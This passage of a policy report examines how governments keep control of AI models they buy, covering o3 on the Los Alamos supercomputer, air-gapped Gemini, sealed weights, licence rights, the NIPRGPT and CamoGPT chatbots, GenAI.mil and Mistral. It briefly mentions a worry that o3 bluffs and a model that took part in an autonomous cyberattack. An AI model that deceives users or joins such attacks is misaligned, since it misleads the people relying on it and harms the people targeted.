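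The department could keep an open-weight model on its own machines as a reserve that no company could withdraw. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt "the best commercial and open-source technologies", according to Engadget's *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) also describes generals telephoning small defence AI startups in the weeks after the break. An open-weight reserve would probably do worse than the best closed models on the hardest work, but it could keep producing routine summaries while the military spent another seven months changing suppliers.

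## OpenAI's models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico runs a closed-weight OpenAI model on its supercomputer, Venado. The laboratory belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, and is managed by a contractor, Triad National Security. Unlike most public bodies, it has the hardware and scientists to study or retrain a model. It is unclear whether OpenAI allows this, because the two sides' announcements omit most of the contract's terms.

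### What OpenAI delivered

On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest "o-series" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on its Venado supercomputer. It planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) did not specify which model would be used ("o1 or another o-series model"). OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the deployment but did not describe Microsoft's role.

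OpenAI supplied Los Alamos National Laboratory with its o3 model. Joshua Keating, who visited in January 2026, reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI brought the weights in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) named o3 when it announced on 28 August that the model was running, while NNSA (2025) mentioned only the "latest o-series reasoning models". OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, three weeks before the laboratory's announcement.

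Vox reports that Venado moved to the classified network in August 2025, but the laboratory wrote on 28 August that the move had happened "earlier this year". That would be an odd way to describe the same month, so Vox may have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the move. The laboratory had always planned to use Venado for secret work, such as studying how plutonium ages.

OpenAI's next statement, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), refers to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming any. In 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the laboratories had increased their use of the models there. Newer models may therefore have joined or replaced o3.

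Updating is simpler for customers of OpenAI's cloud service. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 4 August that government users could now get GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI only had to make the model available on machines that already served those customers. At Los Alamos, somebody has to carry the new weights in, install them and test them. The delay can be useful because it gives the laboratory more time to hear about incidents involving a model before installing it. The release Kelley described came weeks after one of the new models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack.

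### What the laboratory can do with o3

Nothing in the announcements suggests that the laboratory needs OpenAI's permission to stop the model. It runs the machine, so it can block users or delete the model file. Moving Venado to the classified network was more drastic, since it cut off several unclassified research projects. Stopping o3 would now cause some trouble. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". But the scientists ran simulations for decades without a chatbot and could do so again, though more slowly.

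OpenAI probably cannot shut down o3 remotely, because Venado has no connection to the wider internet. Anthropic is in the same position with Claude in the Pentagon's secure enclaves. But OpenAI may have some influence over how the laboratories use o3. For work on nuclear security, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its own researchers with security clearances. It did not say who reviews the uses or whether OpenAI can refuse one. If it can, OpenAI has the kind of influence over government work that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic a year later.

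Neither side has said whether the laboratory can read the weights. The locked briefcases show that OpenAI worried about theft on the journey, but not how it protected the file afterwards. The laboratory can certainly test the model's answers. It had already helped OpenAI to assess o1's reasoning and to study in wet laboratories whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon.

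How much those tests matter depends on the task. A commenter on *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post about the Vox article, worried about o3's willingness to bluff and hoped the laboratory used it only where people could verify the results. People often can, for example when a physicist runs the code o3 writes or simulates a material it proposes. A summary of old test reports is harder to check without reading the reports.

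The announcements do not mention fine-tuning either. Vox describes the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests as training data for AI, but may be referring to models the laboratory builds itself.

If o3 were fine-tuned on secret reports, it could memorise parts of them, so the government would have to treat the new weights as a nuclear secret and could not give them to OpenAI. The weights would also contain nearly everything valuable in o3, so OpenAI would not want the government to pass them on. The two sides would need to agree beforehand who keeps the weights and who can order their destruction.

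The laboratory's right to keep o3 after the contract ends is just as unclear. The December 2025 statement announced a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the Energy Department, but it leaves future projects to later agreements. The copy on Venado would keep working unless OpenAI had given it an expiry date, though the licence might require the laboratory to delete it.

Even with a permanent licence, the laboratory would need a machine to run o3. Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years on average, according to Vox, so Venado, built in 2024, would last until between 2027 and 2029. Its planned successors, Mission and Vision, will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform, according to NNSA (2026). Somebody would have to adapt the software around o3 to the new chips, and the laboratory might need OpenAI's help.

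Los Alamos has more than enough hardware to run o3 for now. Venado has 2,560 chips that combine an ordinary processor with an AI processor, and the basic version of that chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fit on 11 of these chips, with a little memory left for users' requests.

### Gemini on machines cut off from the internet

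Google sells a more standardised version of the same arrangement. Since August 2025 customers have been able to run its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a set of servers and software installed in the customer's building. "Air-gapped" means the system never connects to the internet or to Google. Google, a partner company or the customer's staff can operate it.

The customer can switch Gemini off, and it can delay installing new versions because they have to cross the air gap. It does not get a readable copy of the weights. What it may fine-tune depends on the tools Google includes, and how long it may keep the model depends on its contract. Los Alamos may be in much the same position, but a Gemini customer can find out its own terms more easily because Google publishes documentation for the product.

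Dropping the supplier is probably harder for the Gemini customer than for Los Alamos. If Los Alamos drops OpenAI, it still has a supercomputer that its own staff were already running. A ministry that drops Google loses the model and may also have to replace the software that manages its servers, accounts and logs. While it stays with Google, though, the ministry can use an advanced model on a closed network without employing people who can run a supercomputer.

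Google and Nvidia say the product supports confidential computing, a way to protect data and software even from the people who administer the machine.

### How a machine runs weights that its owner cannot read

Ordinary encryption protects weights in a briefcase or on a disk, but a chip cannot do useful multiplication with scrambled numbers. At some point the machine has to unscramble them, and on a normal computer an administrator could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. A typical system works as follows:

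1. The supplier encrypts the weights and delivers the scrambled file, which is useless without the key.
2. The customer's machine sets up a protected area of memory. The processor encrypts everything in that area with another key, which never leaves the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets nonsense.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The processor then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement is called an attestation.
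4. A key server that the supplier trusts checks the attestation. If the chip is genuine and the software is exactly the version that the supplier approved, the server sends the key for the weights in a form that only the protected area can read.
5. The software unscrambles the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the AI chip. That chip holds them in readable form while it works but blocks attempts to read them from outside.
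6. Users send in requests and receive answers. When the machine shuts down, the readable copy disappears, and the process starts again from step 2.

The supplier's approved software determines what the customer can do with the model. If the software only answers requests, the customer has black-box access, even though the weights are on its own premises. The supplier could add a function that reports the model's internal activity, or one that fine-tunes the weights on the customer's data and keeps the result sealed. The customer cannot add these functions itself, because any change to the software would change the fingerprint, and the server would not send the key.

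The key server can also act as an off switch. If it belongs to the supplier and the customer's machine contacts it over a network, the supplier can withhold the key the next time the machine starts. An air-gapped machine cannot contact the server, so the supplier has to leave the key on site, for example in a tamper-resistant box. If that key never expires, the model can run for as long as the hardware lasts, but if it expires every 90 days, the supplier can end the service by not sending a new one. A government negotiating for sealed weights should therefore ask who holds the key and when it expires. OpenAI and Los Alamos have not said whether o3 runs under such a system.

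### Whom the sealing keeps out

Sealing reduces the damage that a stolen disk, a dishonest administrator or a hacker could do to the supplier. According to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, weights are attractive targets because American companies have far more computing power than their foreign rivals, and a rival that steals a finished model can save much of the computation needed to develop its own. The government also has a reason to want the weights well protected. The paper warns that if a spy breaks into a weapons laboratory to steal a commercial model, officials may mistake the theft for preparation to attack nuclear systems and retaliate more severely than they would against ordinary industrial espionage.

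Sealing works less well against the customer itself. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an unprotected machine can pass the check in step 4 and receive the key to the weights. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, do not promise to protect against physical tampering.

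The owner of the building can do that, and a nuclear weapons laboratory surely has people with the skill. A supplier that sends its weights there still has to rely on the contract and the law to stop the laboratory from opening them. Sealing the weights also doesn't prevent a customer from collecting a million answers and training another model to imitate them, although suppliers' terms usually forbid it.

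The technique helps the customer too. If the attested software also reports a fingerprint of the weights, the customer can confirm each day that it is running the same file as the day before. A customer who uses a model through an API has to infer this from the answers. The fingerprint cannot reveal a fault that was already in the weights when the supplier sealed them.

### What rights a government licence includes

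When an American agency buys commercial software, it normally gets the same licence as the supplier's other customers, as long as the terms are lawful and meet the agency's needs. It has to negotiate for any further rights it needs. OpenAI sold access to o3 to the general public, so the model would probably count as commercial. Minor changes for a government customer do not alter that. A model trained specially for classified work, such as Claude Gov, is a harder case because people could disagree about whether the changes were minor.

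The government can claim more if the software is not commercial, especially if it paid for the development. The Defense Department's standard rules work roughly like this:

| Type of software | What the government may do without negotiating further |
|---|---|
| Commercial | Whatever the supplier's licence allows |
| Noncommercial, developed with the supplier's money | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it for its own use |
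| Noncommercial, developed with money from both | Also share it with other contractors for government work, and usually use it without limits after five years |
| Noncommercial, developed with the government's money | Use, change and share it without limits |

Oddly, this rule automatically gives the government a right to modify a program that a company wrote for the military at the company's own expense, but may give it no such right in a chatbot that the company sells to everyone. The rule assures commercial companies that they can sell to the government without giving up control of their products, as Congress and the Pentagon wanted.

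These categories do not settle what Los Alamos may do. The Energy Department follows the same general approach to commercial software but adds its own rules. Triad, rather than the government, may have signed the agreement. It may also be a research partnership rather than a purchase, which would mean different terms on intellectual property.

It is also unclear whether weights count as software. The Defense Department's definition covers programs, source code, algorithms and related material needed to recreate them, but excludes databases. Weights are numbers that a program uses, so a lawyer could argue that they are closer to a database and belong under the rules for technical data. Those rules give the government broad rights to some information it needs to operate and maintain equipment.

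That argument might not help the government much. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis of the Pentagon's AI purchases, Trope explains that the department usually seeks rights to data for installing, operating and maintaining equipment and for training its users. Those rights do not usually cover upgrades, and fine-tuning a model looks much more like an upgrade than routine maintenance. A contract can avoid the dispute by mentioning the weights and listing what the agency may do with them.

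Shared funding would cause another dispute. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and the Army pays it $5 million to fine-tune a special version. The fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, so nobody can separate the part the Army paid for from the rest. The Army could claim that both sides paid for the new model. The company would reply that the original was a separate, privately funded product and that the Army paid only for the changes.

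Engineers can make ownership easier to settle by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the originals. The Army could then own the extra weights, perhaps a few gigabytes, and keep them when the contract ends, but they would be useless without the original model.

### Why officials want more and suppliers resist

In August 2025, the month Los Alamos announced that o3 was running, the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems. Trope says the department needs to be able to modify and upgrade these systems "with or without" the original contractor. The department learned this from aircraft and vehicles, where other companies can't compete for repairs if only the manufacturer has the drawings. A 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that missing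 rights to technical data had limited the Army's and Air Force's plans for maintaining equipment including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft.

The comparison with aircraft only partly holds. With readable weights and permission to change them, the Pentagon could hire another company to remove an unwanted refusal or adapt the model to a new kind of report. But an aircraft may fly for 40 years, whereas o3 was behind OpenAI's best model within four months of its release, so the right to repair it for decades would be worth very little. The weights also wouldn't be enough for another company to build the next generation, which requires training data, expertise and an enormous amount of computing.

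Suppliers have more to lose than an aircraft manufacturer does, because a thief with readable weights can run the product the same day on rented chips, without having to build a factory as a thief with a fighter's drawings would. A company may also fear that people will blame it for what an altered version does, and that its other customers will ask for the same rights. These are good reasons to charge a lot for a readable copy, but weaker reasons to refuse a customer that only wants to keep running a sealed model after the contract ends, since the weights would be as secure as before.

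Federal contract law already gives agencies one protection that private customers seldom have. Trope points out that a standard clause requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" with its work while a dispute is unresolved. A supplier bound by that clause could not withhold promised updates during a dispute. It could still decline the next contract, as Google did after its employees protested against Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage.

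Trope thinks the Pentagon's guide set out a coherent strategy of planning for the rights the department needed and negotiating them with contractors, but that the department undermined this strategy in early 2026 by threatening and punishing Anthropic. The criticism is persuasive, because a company that has watched a customer punish another supplier over contract terms has less reason to trust that customer with its weights.

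Some arrangements fall between a sealed copy and a readable one. A contract could let the government run the installed version for two years after the end date, or let cleared government experts examine the weights on the supplier's premises. The supplier could also place a readable copy with a neutral third party, which would release it if the company went bankrupt or withdrew from government work. Los Alamos has the chips and staff to use such a copy, but most agencies would have to pay somebody to run it.

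## The chatbots that the US Air Force and Army ran themselves

In 2024 the US Air Force and the US Army each launched a chatbot that its own staff ran. About 700,000 people had used the Air Force's NIPRGPT by the time the Air Force closed it on 31 December 2025. Three weeks earlier, the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, which gives its whole workforce access to commercial models. The Army kept its chatbot, CamoGPT, but only as a research project. Both services had found that running a chatbot gave them useful control but required more machines and people than they had.

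### The models and their operators

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the chatbot NIPRGPT at its site in Rome, New York, and opened it in June 2024 on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified work. AFRL's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* called it an "experimental bridge" that staff could use while commercial products went through security checks. The laboratory began by running open-source models on its own systems. It did not train them or use users' conversations to refine them.

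The Air Force never published a list of the models. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, they included customised versions of two closed-weight models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These accounts are consistent if the laboratory added commercial models after the launch. In that case, it could probably read the weights of the early models but only use the later ones.

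The Army's CamoGPT team hosted published models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. "Our team does not train LLMs," Aidan Doyle, one of its data engineers, told Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*. In early 2025 CamoGPT relied on Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, according to WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*. Meta's usage policy for Llama prohibits military uses, but the company made an exception for American national security agencies in November 2024.

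Three service members and five contractors built and ran CamoGPT, which had 75,000 users by August 2025. It worked on the Pentagon's unclassified and secret networks. But a listing on Tradewinds, a Pentagon marketplace for AI products, put it at level 4 on the nine-level scale of technical maturity, which normally means that a technology has worked in a laboratory.

The Air Force offered NIPRGPT free to units and users, but the machines and contractors still cost money, and neither service's announcements include a total. If eight people each cost $250,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the staff would cost $2 million a year before any hardware.

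### What the services could do as operators

The operators could see how people used the system. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) told users that the system logged and audited every interaction. Officials had worried that people would ask how to make something destructive, but users mostly wanted help with summaries, drafts and computer code. "People are just trying to get time back," Collen Roller, NIPRGPT's creator, said on a panel covered by TechTarget. Under API-only access, the supplier would have held most of the interaction logs.

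The services could also choose and test their models. The Army centre behind CamoGPT considered the underlying model "expendable" and planned to replace it when a better one appeared. A certified military red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested NIPRGPT's infrastructure and models. A downloaded model also stays the same until its operators change it.

No company could object to a particular use, either. WIRED's article describes the Army's contested use of CamoGPT to help remove material on diversity, equity and inclusion from its training documents. Meta did not run the model, so it could not see or stop this work. People who welcomed Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 as an outside check on a security agency would consider that a drawback.

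### Hardware, approvals and helpdesks

Five months after NIPRGPT launched, AFRL's AI lead, Amanda Bullock, said "the compute is not there," referring to both the military's own supercomputers and its commercial vendors, according to DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Launches New NIPRGPT Generative AI Tool* reported that the laboratory had limited the number of users from the beginning and expected a waiting list.

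Llama 3.3 shows why numbers matter so much. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. While it works on a request, the machine also stores intermediate results for every token so that it need not recalculate them for each new word. These come to about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for a document of 8,000 tokens. A typical AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, so:

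requests at once = (640 − 140) / 2.6 ≈ 190

If 1% of 700,000 users sent such a document at the same moment, the service would need about 37 servers to handle them all at once. With fewer servers, some users would have to wait.

Security also took a lot of work. A military system needs an "authority to operate", a document in which a senior official accepts the remaining risk after assessors have checked the system against a long list of controls. NIPRGPT had one for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. A separate defence agency monitored the system for intrusions, and the laboratory's engineers handled incidents and users' questions. Any new model had to meet purchasing and security rules before it was added, so a team could not replace even an "expendable" model in an afternoon.

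These people needed to understand what the model was, though few needed to know how to train one. Even the people writing advice had a limited understanding of it. In March 2025 the Army published a guide, Pharathikoune (2025), *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, that described CamoGPT as a platform for optimising maintenance, logistics and supply chains, when it was a chatbot running general-purpose language models. The guide sensibly told readers to have an expert check every answer.

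### The Army blocks NIPRGPT

That guide recommended both chatbots. A month later, the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, explained the decision in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). He said NIPRGPT had been "great for training" but was not secure enough for personal information or, in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data. He also wanted AI tools to keep the records the Army needs to answer freedom of information requests. Another Army official, Gabriel Chiulli, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Army was moving from experiments to "doing AI for real".

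In its FAQ, cleared for release in July, the Air Force maintains that NIPRGPT met every applicable requirement and had passed independent assessments. It also forbids users to enter personal information, health records or export-controlled data. Both services could be right, because a system can be secure enough for the data it allows and still be unsuitable for an office that handles personnel files, especially if only a warning in the terms of use keeps those files out.

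The Army had another product ready, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which it launched in May. The company Ask Sage ran it under a contract worth up to $49 million over five years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. The workspace offered commercial models and several open ones. Soldiers could use it free for 30 days, after which their organisation had to pay for a subscription.

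Garciga saw no reason for the government to spend money on problems that banks and hospitals were already paying companies to solve. Some AI companies, which had a commercial interest in the matter, had made the same complaint about NIPRGPT. AFRL largely agreed. Bullock said that she hoped commercial tools would "vastly surpass" NIPRGPT, and that her team often told keen users that a small business already sold what they wanted.

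### Three weeks to move out

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. In a launch message quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, Hegseth told staff that AI "should be your teammate" and that he expected every one of them to log in and learn it. The platform was approved for sensitive unclassified data and open to all three million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

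The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026. Instead, in December 2025, it sent users a memo telling them to move to GenAI.mil or another approved system before the contract ended on 31 December (DefenseScoop, *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*). Chat histories and workspaces would become unavailable, and uploaded files would not transfer automatically. The Air Force told users to "export or reconstitute" any important material that existed only in NIPRGPT, but gave them no export tool. It also acknowledged that GenAI.mil might not meet every need.

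Microsoft gives departing cloud customers 90 days to retrieve their data. The Air Force, which controlled its system and could have written an export tool at any time in 18 months, gave its own staff about three weeks before the shutdown. Running a system yourself evidently does not make it easy to leave, because somebody still has to build a way to export the data. The memo was also unclear about what would happen to the stored data, which lends some support to the Army's worry about records.

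By contrast, an Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop in January 2026 that the service would keep CamoGPT as a place to test AI agents and other new tools (*Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out*, 2026). CamoGPT had gained its users "in the absence of an enterprise AI platform solution", but the Army now had one. The Marine Corps was dropping its older tools, while the Coast Guard kept improving its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton.

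Later in 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine called GenAI.mil "the only approved AI platform", which seems to contradict the Army's statement unless the policy had changed or the magazine meant platforms for everyday use. CamoGPT's parent centre was still active in August, when it and the company EdgeRunner AI announced an open-weight model called EdgeRunner-Camo. The model was fine-tuned on Army data, including data from CamoGPT, for use on machines with no outside connection (Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*).

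Doyle had wanted an Army-specific model because it would recognise the service's acronyms and doctrine. Some evidence supports his view. An earlier EdgeRunner model with 20 billion weights matched or beat OpenAI's far larger GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, except in two settings. But EdgeRunner wrote the test sets, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

### What users gained and lost

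Sean Rugge and Silas Schaeffer, who worked on training for the Marine Corps, tried GenAI.mil soon after it opened. In *A first look at GenAI.mil*, they praised its security and reported that it turned a PDF into a slide presentation and made a good chart from an activity report. But they had to upload their files again for every new query, and there was no API. Without an API, a logistics program cannot query the model, so a person has to copy the data in and the answer out.

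People who had used the services' own chatbots may have felt these gaps most. NIPRGPT stored each user's documents in a workspace. CamoGPT let users share a set of prompts and files with colleagues, define their own tools, or build programs that connected to it.

The complaint about the API was soon outdated. A few months later, Schaeffer reported in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* that GenAI.mil had added one, along with newer Gemini models, image generation and a tool for building agents. But the API often failed to connect, and the platform could not produce a spreadsheet file or remember earlier conversations. Schaeffer's agent could write a morning news briefing but not email it to him. He thought the blocked memory might be a security measure. Users could request the missing features, but they could no longer ask a small in-house team for them or build a substitute on top of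 the platform.

Training was uneven too. The Pentagon had promised free courses, but SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reports that users told DefenseScoop in December they had received no training or guidance. The department has since created a task force, led by two captains, that places technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to help them use the platform (Collins 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

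The clearest gain was reach:

| Platform | Date | Reported users |
|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | First three months | More than 80,000 |
| CamoGPT | August 2025 | 75,000 |
| NIPRGPT | December 2025 | More than 700,000 in all |
| GenAI.mil | June 2026 | More than 1.6 million in all |
| GenAI.mil | 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million in all, about 500,000 of them almost daily |
| GenAI.mil | Late September 2026 | More than 2 million in one week |

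The figures in the last two rows cannot both be right if they measure the same thing. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) attributes the lower figure to James Mazol, a senior research official. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published two days after Mazol spoke, gives the higher one. One of the figures may count visits rather than people.

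Mazol also said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, on "homebrew, bespoke models", when the administration took office in January 2025. NIPRGPT alone had passed that number by September 2024, so his comparison probably overstates how much GenAI.mil increased use. In June CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, reported "tens of millions of prompts" in GenAI.mil's first six months. Even 99 million would average about 62 for each of its 1.6 million users, or two or three a week, so many people had evidently tried the platform without coming to rely on it.

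The move brought better models, but not always quickly. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil (OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026)), and it arrived 203 days later, along with xAI's Grok. Until then the platform had one supplier, despite the Pentagon's policy of using several. ChatGPT arrived with GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 Terra and promised to add it soon (DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

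Buying models did not end the shortage of computing power either. "We don't have the capacity," Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September. He wanted staff to use models of the right size for each job, to reduce the cost of inference. An organisation that has run both a small and a large model on its own work knows which jobs need the large one, while a supplier that charges by the token has less reason to find out.

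### Who is left to judge the models

In December 2023, before the Pentagon began to lose its AI experts, the Government Accountability Office found that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. The department therefore could not properly assess what skills it had or forecast what it would need.

The government then lost technical staff in 2025. In February, 21 engineers, data scientists and other specialists resigned together from what had been the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit that the new administration had turned over to its cost-cutting programme. GSA closed 18F, its in-house software team, on 1 March. Nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service, a small Pentagon team of programmers, left that spring. Most of them were not AI specialists, but they were generally able to tell an agency whether a supplier's software worked. Some expertise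 has moved to the suppliers. OpenAI's head of government business, Joe Larson, for example, is a former senior Pentagon official.

In December 2025 the government also announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for terms of about two years. That is far more people than the three teams lost, but it is only a target, and recruits will leave at about the time they have learned how their agencies work. Technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, are partners in the scheme and may consider its alumni for jobs. A recruit who hopes to work for OpenAI afterwards would have a conflict of interest when testing ChatGPT.

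The Army took a slower route in January 2026 by creating a career path, 49B, for officers who specialise in AI (Joint Base San Antonio). This should keep knowledge inside the service for longer, provided that the Army lets those officers examine models as well as promote their use. Promoting use is also the job of the GenAI.mil task force, whose mission is to speed up adoption.

A government can judge a model by black-box testing, without running a chatbot for 700,000 people. If an expert takes ten minutes to check an answer, checking 1,000 answers takes 167 hours, about a month's work for one person. CamoGPT's team of eight could have compared several models in a month while keeping a small system running.

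The operators had the material for good tests, which a buyer easily loses. At NIPRGPT's launch Chandra Donelson, the Air Force's acting data and AI chief, said the service was "not committing to any single model or technology or vendor" (AFCEA's *Air Force Enables ‘Responsible’ Experimenting With Generative AI*). She wanted to learn which models did best on the service's own tasks, and eighteen months of real requests were an excellent source of those. Officials later credited NIPRGPT's data with shaping the Pentagon's AI strategy, but they did not say how its models had compared with Gemini on any of these tasks.

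Running a chatbot only partly prepares a team to oversee a commercial model. An engineer who keeps a server running learns about memory and waiting times, but very little about whether a summary of a maintenance report is accurate, which a mechanic can judge better. The strongest reason to keep a team like CamoGPT's is that it can test an open-weight model and the commercial ones on the same questions, and tell the department how much better the product it pays for is. France's defence ministry has gone further and set up its own AI agency. The Air Force could have started more cheaply by saving a few thousand of NIPRGPT's requests, with the sensitive details removed and the correct answers added, before the contract ran out.

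## Models a state can keep: Mistral in France and Apertus in Switzerland

France's armed forces ministry set up its AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024 and now gets language models from Mistral, a French company. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus and published its training records along with its weights. Both arrangements protect a government from losing a model because of a decision by the US government or an American AI company. Mistral's models are stronger, but anyone can examine how Apertus was trained.

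### What France agreed with Mistral

AMIAD and Mistral signed a first protocol on 4 March 2025. Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) describes two parts: joint research on subjects such as robotics and models that run on board military equipment, and work to turn some products into versions that French forces could use on a large scale.

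A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* lists who may use it: the armed services and public bodies under the ministry, including the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. They can get models, assistants, document-processing tools and Mistral's help with them. The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value.

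Mistral said its technology would run entirely on France's own systems rather than on foreign or commercial clouds, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. The company will also fine-tune models on defence data (Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). The announcements do not specify who will own the fine-tuned weights, or whether AMIAD may change them without the company. As at Los Alamos, weights fine-tuned on secret files would be secret too, so the ministry will presumably want to keep the only copy.

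AMIAD oversees the agreement. According to the Ministère des Armées, AMIAD's director answers to the minister through a committee that the minister chairs and whose permanent members include the chief of the defence staff and the head of arms procurement. An AMIAD engineer who finds a dangerous fault is therefore only a few levels below someone who can order every service to stop using the model. France's defence AI strategy had €130 million in the 2024 budget, which the government intended to double by the end of its current military spending plan, while the US Army's CamoGPT had a team of eight.

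The ministry also has ASGARD, a classified supercomputer for AI. Ruitenberg (2024) described the plan in *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*, and the Ministère des Armées reported in 2025 that the machine had opened. Mistral's models may well run on it, but Army Recognition says only that the computer and the agreement are two parts of one strategy. For everyday work, the ministry has its own platform, GenIAl.intradef, which answers questions, summarises, translates and transcribes. The Ministère des Armées says the platform's first chat model is adapted to military vocabulary and will keep improving.

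Thierry (2026) reports in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* that by October 2026 the partnership with Mistral covered drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and helping to run a robotics unit called Pendragon. These uses need very different checks, because a lawyer can read a draft contract before anyone signs it, but there may be no time for anyone to read an instruction to a moving robot.

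### What a French supplier changes

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic cut off government users in allied countries. The department had no comparable authority to make Mistral stop serving the French army. A French court can settle a contract dispute between Mistral and the ministry, and the French parliament can change the law if it is inadequate, which gives France control that no contract with an American supplier could.

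Domestic law protects a state less against the other ways of losing a supplier. A French company can go bankrupt, fall behind its rivals or decide to stop working on robots for the army. It can also have foreign owners. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and its investors include Samsung, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). France can block foreign takeovers of sensitive companies but cannot make investors fund the next model.

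Choosing a domestic supplier can also make it harder for a government to switch. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from several American companies, but if France insists on a French supplier of large general-purpose models, it has almost no alternative to Mistral. The ministry could fall back on the models it already has or on foreign open-weight ones, and it would need software that works with either.

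France's arms procurement agency seems to have seen a similar problem. In late 2026 it began a broad review of its contract clauses to require open architectures that can accept AI from start-ups and from AMIAD (La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026)). If a command system exchanges data with its model in a published format, AMIAD can connect a different model without asking the system's manufacturer. France's ability to leave a supplier probably depends more on published formats than on the supplier's nationality.

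For most of Europe, Mistral is a foreign company. A Belgian ministry that used Mistral's API would depend on French law and politics. That may worry the ministry less than depending on American law and politics, but it is the same kind of dependence. The ministry would be safer with a copy of the weights.

### Weights that nobody can take back

Mistral released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that the company was pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Governments shared that worry and had tested the model during a roughly three-week public preview before the release.

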